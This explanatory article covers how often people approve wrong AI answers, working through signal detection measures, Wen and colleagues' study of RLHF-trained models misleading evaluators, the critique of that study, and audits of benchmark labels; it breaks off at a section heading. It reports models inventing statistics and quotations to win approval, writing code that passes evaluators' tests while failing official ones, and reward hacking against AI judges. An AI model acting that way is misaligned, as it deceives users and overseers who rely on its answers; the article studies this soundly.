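# Measuring how often people accept wrong AI answers

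## What false acceptance is and how it is counted

A false acceptance occurs when a person checking an AI system's answer judges it correct even though it is wrong. The checker might be a programmer reading code that a model wrote, a student deciding whether to rely on a worked solution, or a paid annotator marking a chatbot's reply as right or wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that checkers judge correct. If a model gives 100 wrong answers and the checkers approve 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

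To measure false acceptance, an experimenter shows AI outputs to a group of people (the evaluators) and records their verdicts. The experimenter then compares each verdict with a gold label, which is the verdict the study treats as correct. The gold label may come from an exam answer key, software tests, or experts who had no time limit.

The rate matters beyond the individual user because developers train language models on human evaluations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people evaluate a set of model outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those evaluations, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether the output is correct, how a human rater with limited time evaluates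 it, and the reward model's score, which stands in for the rater's evaluation because asking a person at every step would cost too much. Training uses only the score. If raters approve well-argued wrong answers, the reward model will tend to score such answers highly, and the language model can then score as well with a convincing error as with a correct answer. Many developers collect comparisons between two outputs instead of evaluations of one, in which case the equivalent mistake is to prefer the wrong output.

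### Four rates from one table

Every judgment in a study of this kind falls into one of four cells.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | correct acceptance (CA) | false acceptance (FA) |
| Evaluator rejects | false rejection (FR) | correct rejection (CR) |

With the abbreviations standing for the number of judgments in each cell, the rates are:

- False acceptance rate = FA / (FA + CR)
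- Correct acceptance rate = CA / (CA + FR)
- Approval rate = (CA + FA) / (CA + FA + FR + CR)
- False trust = FA / (FA + CA)

The false acceptance rate and false trust are easy to confuse because both have the number of wrong outputs approved as their numerator. The false acceptance rate divides this number by all the wrong outputs, while false trust divides it by all the approved ones. A manager who wants to know how likely a reviewer is to let a given error through needs the false acceptance rate. A customer who wants to know how likely an approved answer is to be wrong needs false trust. False trust also changes with the wrong-answer share (the proportion of the outputs shown that are wrong), even if evaluators approve right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before.

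The approval rate is the easiest of the four to collect because it requires no gold label, but it is also the least informative for the same reason. It rises when a model gets better and also when a model only becomes more persuasive. Wen and colleagues therefore report approval alongside correctness and check whether approval rises faster than correctness.

### One event, several names

Published studies use different names for a false acceptance. The name depends on what the evaluator is supposed to detect, which researchers often leave implicit. If the target is a correct output, approving a wrong one is a "false positive" or a "false alarm", as in the "human false positive rate" of Wen and colleagues. If the target is an error, approving a wrong output is a "miss", and a "false alarm" is the rejection of a correct one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the second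 convention in a study of language models that audit other models' recommendations.

A reader who mixes up the two conventions can badly misread a result. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, human experts checked the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. The experts' 10% "false-alarm rate" is the share of *correct* outputs that they disputed, but a reader using the first convention would take it for a very low rate of false acceptance. The experts caught only 44% of the planted errors. The remaining 56% is an upper limit on false acceptance, because the experts gave agreement ratings and only a rating of 2 or below counted as a catch, so some of the uncaught errors may have received a middling rating rather than approval. *EduPanel* also uses "false positive" for one type of planted error, not for a verdict by the experts.

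Measures with the same name may have different denominators. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. It calls following wrong advice a "false alarm", but counts it only where the person's first judgment disagreed with the AI's. In those cases, people kept their own correct judgment 80% of the time, so the false alarm rate was 20%.

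The 20% figure leaves out cases where people had already made the AI's mistake on their own. The AI was wrong in about 23% of all cases, made up of 13% where people initially disagreed with it and 10% where they had already made the same mistake. Counting both groups, people ended up agreeing with (10 + 0.20 × 13) / 23, or roughly 55%, of all wrong advice. The calculation uses rounded averages and Berger and colleagues' assumption that nobody abandons a judgment that the AI shares, so the result should be read as "somewhat over half". The gap between 20% and 55% is still far too large for rounding to explain.

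### A worked example

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked whether the explanation attached to an AI answer affects how people judge the answer. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges. They deliberately chose participants who had enough schooling to follow an argument about such a problem but mostly too little to solve it. People who can work out the answer don't need the explanation, so testing them would have revealed little about the explanation's effect.

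The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long intermediate text before it answers. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and judged each one correct or incorrect. Half of the problems were the same for everybody, and the researchers drew the rest at random from a larger set. The session took about 20 minutes and paid \$3, plus \$0.25 for each correct judgment.

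Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second saw the answer with the model's full reasoning trace (its intermediate text), and a third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth read an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer.

The study reports accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) and recall, which here is another word for the correct acceptance rate. These two are enough to recover false acceptance. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the plain average of the correct acceptance rate and the share of wrong answers that people rejected:

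accuracy = ½ × correct acceptance + ½ × (1 − false acceptance)

and therefore

false acceptance = 1 + correct acceptance − 2 × accuracy

With the answer only, recall was 60.9% and accuracy 53.8%, so false acceptance was 1 + 0.609 − 1.076 = 0.533, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 58% for the one-sided explanation (recall 75.0%, accuracy 58.3%) and 47% for the arguments for and against (recall 67.7%, accuracy 60.4%). This is often the only way to get the rate from a paper that reports standard classification scores, but Palod and colleagues also publish it directly, as "misjudgment". The table uses their published values, which differ from the derived ones by little more than a percentage point at most.

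| Condition | Approval rate | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, while false acceptance is highest with the one-sided explanation, at 58.0%.

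People who read the one-sided explanation approved 58 of 100 wrong answers and 74 of 100 right ones, so 43.9% of their 132 approvals were wrong. People who saw only the answer approved 52 wrong answers and 58 right ones, so 47.3% of their 110 approvals were wrong. (The percentages for this group fit 96 answers of each kind, so one participant's data is probably missing.) The one-sided explanation made people more willing to approve both right and wrong answers. Approvals of right answers rose more, so errors made up a smaller share of all approvals.

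Palod and colleagues mix up the two measures. They write that only the arguments for and against reduced false trust below the level seen with the answer alone. By their own definition and figures, all four kinds of explanation did so.

The differences are also less certain than they look. The 95% interval for false acceptance runs from 48.2% to 67.2% with the one-sided explanation and from 37.2% to 56.8% with arguments for and against. In a regression that accounts for differences between participants and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with arguments on both sides (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). None of the other three conditions differed reliably from the two-sided one in false acceptance, and the intervals for false trust overlap across all five conditions. The study therefore gives decent evidence that people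 accept more wrong answers with a one-sided explanation than with a two-sided one, but rather weak evidence about how the other conditions rank.

### Discrimination and the threshold

An evaluator can have a low false acceptance rate either by being good at spotting errors or by rejecting nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. According to Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, radar researchers developed the theory in the early 1950s. Psychologists soon adopted it to study human decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Berger and colleagues built on their proposal.

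The theory starts from the idea that each output leaves the evaluator with an impression of how sound it looks. Impressions vary. Correct outputs look sounder on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The evaluator approves whatever looks sounder than a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation:

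d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If evaluators approve wrong outputs as often as correct ones, d′ is zero.

The position of the threshold is a separate quantity. The usual measure is the bias, c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)], which is zero when the threshold lies midway between the curves and negative when the evaluator leans towards approval. (Chen and colleagues, who treat errors as the target, have the sign the other way round: for them a negative c is a leaning towards rejection.)

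Take three invented groups of evaluators, all with a d′ of exactly 1, who judge a set of outputs of which half are wrong.

| Threshold | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| Midway | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| High | 50% | 16% | 67% |

The group with the low threshold accepts three times as many errors as the group with the high one, although the two groups are equally accurate and equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anderson gives students a similar example, in which a spiritualist and a sceptic listen for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist reports a voice in 92% of the clips that contain one and in 48% of those that do not, while the sceptic's figures are 58% and 9%. Their d′ values are nearly equal, at 1.46 and 1.54.

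The threshold often moves for reasons other than skill. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains in its outline of the theory that observers can adjust it to the payoffs for each kind of right and wrong response. Two experiments with equally capable evaluators may therefore report very different false acceptance rates because evaluators in one had less to lose by rejecting an answer.

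Using the rates published by Palod and colleagues, the formula gives a d′ of 0.16 for the answer alone, 0.39 for the summary, 0.44 for the one-sided explanation, 0.54 for the arguments for and against and 0.57 for the full trace. Discrimination was poor in every condition. It was nearly the same with the trace and the two-sided arguments, but false acceptance was 54% with the trace and 47% with the two-sided arguments. Most of that gap comes from the threshold, since c is −0.39 with the trace and −0.19 with the two-sided arguments. The similar d′ values are hard to reconcile with the study's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On these numbers the trace helped just as much, and it also made people more willing to accept answers. However, with about 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the standard error of each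 d′ is roughly 0.18, even if all the verdicts are treated as independent.

In all five conditions c is negative, which means participants leaned towards approval. Under the theory's simple form, a threshold midway between the curves would have earned them the most, because half the answers were wrong and the bonus for correctly rejecting an answer was the same as for correctly approving one.

The threshold for accepting an answer can also be too high. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested as auditors had a false acceptance rate below 1% for flawed recommendations, with the disconfirming evidence always in view. But one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% once these came with a detailed account of the checks supposedly carried out. Berger and colleagues found a milder form of this in people, who adopted correct AI advice in only 34% of cases where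 it contradicted their first judgment. In one of their datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people 51%. People would have made better decisions there by following the AI more often, but they would also have accepted more of its errors.

The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. A study can't test that assumption with a single pair of rates. It needs rates at several thresholds from the same evaluators, which it can get by asking how confident they are. Even the simple formula requires the correct acceptance rate. If a paper reports only false acceptance, readers can't tell whether the evaluators missed the errors or just tended to accept answers in general.

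## One study from start to finish, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. They trained language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Wen and colleagues call a rise in approval without a matching rise in correctness "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", to distinguish it from cases where researchers instruct or train a model to mislead.

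### Two tasks and three kinds of reward

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which each question is about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Of the four original options, Wen and colleagues kept the right one and the wrong one that had received the most votes, so every error the evaluators saw was tempting. The model had to choose one of the two options and write an argument for it.

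The programming problems came from APPS, a dataset of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Both kinds of gold label can be wrong, but neither depends on the study's evaluators.

Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on 531 examples to answer questions and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 reference solutions to write programs. The "before" figures come from the outputs of these starting models.

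For the reading task, they then ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. They trained a task-specific reward model on 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, and a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.

There were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so they used a fixed rule that rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49. The programming model was therefore trained against a reasonable approximation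 of a hurried human check, but not against a reward learned from human evaluations, which RLHF normally uses.

### Who judged, and what counted as approval

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. After each person judged ten practice arguments, the researchers removed those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering who knew Python. They kept 10, after removing people who submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's or tested programs carelessly.

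This screening probably lowers the measured rates. Someone who agrees with everything has a false acceptance rate of 100%, so removing such people leaves a more careful group than the one recruited.

Readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two options was right, using the passage, the question and the model's argument. That was too little time to read a 5,000-token passage properly, so they had to search it for the relevant part. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more on both tasks. The reading task paid \$3 for a correct judgment and \$1.50 for an incorrect one, while pay on the programming task also depended on how confident evaluators said they were.

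Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection, which also lowers the false acceptance rate.

To choose the outputs, Wen and colleagues first drew 200 questions that the starting and trained models had either both answered correctly or both answered wrongly, in balanced numbers. They then added 50 questions that only one of the models had answered correctly. To estimate correctness, approval and the evaluators' overall error rate, they reweighted the verdicts to match the natural mix of questions. They computed false acceptance only from the questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per comparison.

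That restriction makes the reading comparison unusually well controlled. Each question has two options, so when both models are wrong, they have chosen the same answer. Evaluators therefore saw the same passage, question and wrong answer before and after training, and only the argument differed. The programming comparison is less controlled, because two programs can fail the same problem in different ways and to different degrees.

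### What happened to the rates

| Setup | False acceptance | Evaluators' error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points (65.1 − 41.0 and 47.9 − 29.6), and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. The 24.1-point increase is for the task-specific reward. With the general reward, the increase was 23.5 points.

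An evaluator who guessed between the two options would side with a wrong model half the time. Before the model's training, evaluators did so slightly less often, at 41.0% and 46.7%. Afterwards they did so much more than half the time, so the trained model's arguments evidently drew them towards the wrong options.

Both rows of the table use the same starting model on the reading task, but its baseline is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. This is probably because each comparison includes only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong. Each trained model gets different questions wrong, so the starting model's rate is based on a different set of questions each time. Each baseline is based on about 100 verdicts and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points in either direction, so a gap of 5.7 points is not surprising. By the same rough calculation, the margin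 on each before-and-after increase is about 14 points. The increases are too large to be noise, but their exact sizes are not reliable.

The other two columns help to show whether the evaluators' discrimination fell or only their threshold for approval moved. With w for the wrong-answer share, FA for the false acceptance rate and CA for the correct acceptance rate:

approval rate = w × FA + (1 − w) × CA

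error rate = w × FA + (1 − w) × (1 − CA)

Subtracting one from the other removes false acceptance. If the wrong-answer share stays about the same, as it did here, then

change in CA = (change in approval − change in error rate) / (2 × (1 − w))

About half the answers on the reading task were wrong, so the divisor is close to 1. Correct acceptance fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward (6.0 − 15.6) and rose by about 2 with the general reward (9.4 − 7.4). It hardly changed for programs. Evaluators approved many more wrong outputs after the model's training but almost no more correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart. By contrast, one-sided explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues led people to approve more answers, both right and wrong.

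The evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were often irrelevant, and it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model was more consistent. On a question about open-access publishing, it made up statistics, and the evaluator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". On the programming problems, the evaluator's first test often exposed the starting model's mistakes. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first one.

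### Checks on the evaluators

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible people could have produced the whole effect. The error rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% for programs. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The last is marginal because only ten people judged programs. All three tests count false acceptances and false rejections together, so they support the rise in false acceptance only indirectly.

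Evaluators might also have tried less hard with the trained model's outputs. But on the programming task, they spent longer on those outputs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. That rules out hasty clicking, but we can't use the times to compare effort because everyone reached the limit.

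In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with perfect ones, rewarding models only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this was partly because training did not reward good arguments, so the model's weak explanations left many evaluators unsure. The result suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than the optimisation method. The later dispute is largely about why that reward was so poor.

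### The critique

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on the study and began by re-running its code. They published what they found as a critique in ICLR's 2026 blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that the training in this experiment was too defective to show how often the ordinary process leads models to mislead people.

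The main defect is that, during RLHF, the code cut each passage shown to the reading model to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it could at least answer most of the questions from the full passages, getting 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions right. A model that can't find the answer in the text can still earn reward by guessing and then arguing well for its guess.

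The reward models received even less information: only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. They couldn't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one, so they could only score how plausible the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues also noticed that models trained with the original code gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B 88.5% of the time. One would expect this from models that had mostly learned to guess. However, the 98% figure comes from the critics' own training runs, and they did not measure this pattern in the trained models whose outputs the evaluators had judged.

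They then fixed the setup and re-ran the experiment, but only for the general reward model. Both the model and the reward model now received the whole story. Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, so they used a newer model, Llama 3.1. The model also reasoned before answering, whereas before it had answered first and then justified its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

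The repaired version shows that RLHF on this task can make a model much more accurate, but it is less clear which repair was responsible for the gain. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-text defects but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story evidently accounts for most of the gain. But the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This contradicts their statement that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, since in that case restoring the defects should have brought it back.

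Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also fits a two-choice task awkwardly. A model that starts near 50% accuracy has little room to get worse, and even the original model lost only about two points. If a model's accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments grew more persuasive, it would not meet the definition, though this is the kind of model that worries Wen and colleagues. Only human evaluators could have shown whether Chandna and colleagues' models were like this, and the human study was not repeated.

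The repaired version also used new prompts, which told the model that a checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model to distrust the unverified ones. Invented quotations had been one of the original model's most effective tactics, so the repair may have protected the reward model against them more than the passage alone would.

The case is weaker for programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off the problem description in 30% or 35% of cases (they give both figures) and limited programs to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect, and they did not retrain the programming model.

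### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, which Chandna and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. They write that they made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed supervision, and that they did not use the instructions, examples or reward to tell the models to deceive people. They call the work a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a failure so that researchers can study it.

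They make two points about realism. First, many training frameworks cut long inputs short, and although the largest laboratories can probably afford to train on long texts, many other companies can't. Second, they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. Earlier experiments on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the whole text.

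The argument about raters has some merit, since people do approve answers without checking the sources. But the reward model was weaker than the people it was meant to represent. The study's evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it. The judges in the earlier debate experiments lacked the full text but, as Chandna and colleagues point out, had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

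Truncating the model's own input is harder to defend as a simulation of human weakness, because it limits the information available to the model regardless of who the raters are. A developer with a long document and a small context window might face the same problem, but would have good reason to fix it after discovering that the model was answering without the text it needed.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions the missing passage. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so a reader could hardly have learned from the table what each model saw. The paper also repeatedly presents its training as standard practice, which is hard to reconcile with the later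 description of a model organism.

### What the dispute changes

The rates of 65.1% and 70.2% come from people judging arguments by a small model that had usually not been given the evidence and was trained with a reward model that had not been given it either. Such a model will probably produce more fabricated claims than one given the passage. The critique is therefore a good reason not to treat these rates, or the increases of about 24 points, as typical of RLHF's effect on reading questions.

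The dispute does not undermine the human judgments, whatever caused the model to argue as it did. The evaluators saw the passage, so they had the text that was missing in training. The gold labels came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. The same group of evaluators judged both models without knowing which was which, and on the reading task they judged the same wrong answers for both. The trained model's arguments persuaded them to approve far more errors.

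It is unclear how people would judge the repaired model's errors. At 72% accuracy, it would give 28 wrong answers in 100. Even if people accepted all 28, that would be fewer than the 35 or so they accepted from the original trained model, which was wrong about 50 times in 100. The false acceptance rate might fall if the repaired model invents less and so is easier to check, but it might rise if the model supports its remaining errors with real quotations that convince hurried readers.

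The critique weakens the programming result least, because the reward for programs did not depend on a missing passage. Its other weaknesses are the small number of evaluators (ten), a marginal p-value, and a reward that the researchers designed by hand.

No replication of the human study had been found by October 2026. Related experiments suggest that the underlying effect doesn't depend on the defects that Chandna and colleagues found. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on its main test. But a satisfaction rating isn't a judgment of correctness, so this result doesn't measure how often people accept wrong answers.

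In a closer parallel, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge saw the whole question and the whole visible solution. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising because the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. When a second player criticised each solution before the verdict, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

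Kenton and colleagues thus observed the pattern that Wen and colleagues had predicted, with a judge that had all the information it needed but lacked the ability to use it well. This suggests that missing text alone doesn't explain why models learn to win approval for wrong answers. The study doesn't give a human false acceptance rate, because no people judged the solutions, and an AI judge may accept flawed arguments that a person would reject.

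## Deciding which outputs are really wrong

If a gold label is wrong, a study can count an evaluator's correct verdict as an error or miss a real error. Wen and colleagues took their labels from existing datasets, but researchers who study new outputs usually have to make their own.

Researchers first have to decide what counts as wrong, because an AI can reach the right result by breaking the rules. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The benchmark compares the database at the end of each conversation with a target state. Im cites an earlier analysis of the airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the agents' changes to the database broke company policy even where the final state matched the target. If an evaluator rejects such a conversation because of the breach, the benchmark counts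 this as a false rejection. Im therefore asked two annotators to label 120 conversations, judging separately whether the agent had done the task, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone.

### Four ways to make a gold label

The simplest method is an untimed panel, in which several people judge each output with as much time as they need and the majority verdict becomes the label. The labor required grows with the number of people and the difficulty of the task. If three people each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 outputs, they need 500 hours of work in total.

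A majority vote removes most mistakes that people make at random, but it does little about an output that misleads most of them. If a wrong answer persuades 20% of labellers, a majority of five independent labellers will approve it about 6% of the time. If it persuades 60%, the majority will approve it 68% of the time. Split votes point to some of the doubtful labels, but they can't reveal a mistake that every labeller makes. Consistency is also weak evidence of correctness, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. An automated judge in Im's study gave the same verdict on a second reading in 98.2% of conversations, but agreed with the benchmark's label in only 56.2%.

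In expert adjudication, one or more specialists decide, often after seeing the earlier verdicts. This is slow for hard material. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that a typical problem in its mathematics benchmark takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Specialists can also approve a wrong argument. In February 2026, OpenAI published AI-written proofs for First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company thought at least six were probably correct, based on feedback from experts. Mathematicians then found potential holes in at least one of the six.

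The system under test may also influence the adjudicator. In *EduPanel*, a researcher set the gold scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary. The AI's average error was 0.55 points on a five-point scale against these scores, but 0.85 against a consensus of experts who had not seen its output. The commentary may have helped the researcher notice things the experts had missed, or it may have biased the researcher toward the AI's scores. We can't tell which from the two figures, so it is safer to set the labels before anyone reads the commentary.

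When the outputs are programs, a test suite can label each one right or wrong with almost no extra work once someone has written the tests. Persuasive prose doesn't affect the results, but the tests may not match the task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public software projects, with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one problem whose tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A program that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In another case, the tests cover three faults, but the description covers only one of them.

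People often notice overly strict tests when strong models keep failing a problem with the same error message. Lenient tests, which pass incomplete programs, are harder to notice because people have little reason to inspect a program that passed.

A formal check can be valid and still not apply to the output that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but it can't be used to decide whether a reader judged the written proof correctly.

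In the fourth method, the experimenter plants errors. This takes little effort and should guarantee at least one known error, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. A planted error must also actually be wrong. *EduPanel* altered 34 of the AI's scores and later excluded 8 of them because the experts had no clear consensus or checking the score required knowledge from outside the video.

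The rest of the output may contain errors too. An answer based on a falsified source may also not repeat the false claim, as Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, a study of automated judges. They took questions with source passages and changed one claim wherever it appeared in the passages. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%. Three language models answered from the altered passages, and the same models then judged the answers against the originals. Only a little over half of the answers adopted the false claim, so Selvam and Ghosh used a language model to label which ones had. The same problem would arise with human evaluators.

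That label covered only the planted claim, while the judges were asked to report any factual error. Going by the labels, the judges wrongly rejected answers that had avoided the planted claim in 209 of 1,087 verdicts (about 19%). A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the answer contained a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer, for example, credited an accounting rule to the American financial regulator, while the source attributed it to a separate standards board.

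The reviewer also checked nine cases in which a judge had apparently missed the planted claim, and in three of them the answer did not contain it. Such label faults inflate the measured rate of false acceptance, whereas the faults behind the apparent false alarms make evaluators look too strict. A single reviewer applied a strict reading of the sources to a targeted sample, so the review is better evidence of how the labels failed than of how often they did. Even if the 25 cases had been a random sample, genuine false alarms could make up about 12% of the apparent ones.

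### What the 2026 audits found

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500, but many faults remained. In February 2026, the company published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

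OpenAI chose problems for the audit that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. This is a minimum, since the audit did not cover 362 of the problems.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The reviews differed most on lenient tests, which were the main fault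 in 9.4% of all public tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents' review.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, gives a lower figure of 15–24% from an audit of the entire set, but it counts only tasks that are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. If OpenAI's two figures also left out tasks flagged for lenient tests, they would be about 23% and 25%, so the audits' results are closer than they first appear.

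Expert-written questions have similar flaws. Mathematicians wrote and vetted all the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In May 2026, the benchmark carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, correcting the benchmark raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. This suggests that the old version more often marked good answers wrong than bad answers right, although clearer problem statements may also have raised scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier, unambiguous case in which fixing one problem's faulty grader in January 2026 revealed that five model versions had solved it. Stable rankings may be enough for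 comparing models, but a false acceptance rate depends on how each answer is labeled.

### How mislabelled correct outputs raise the rate

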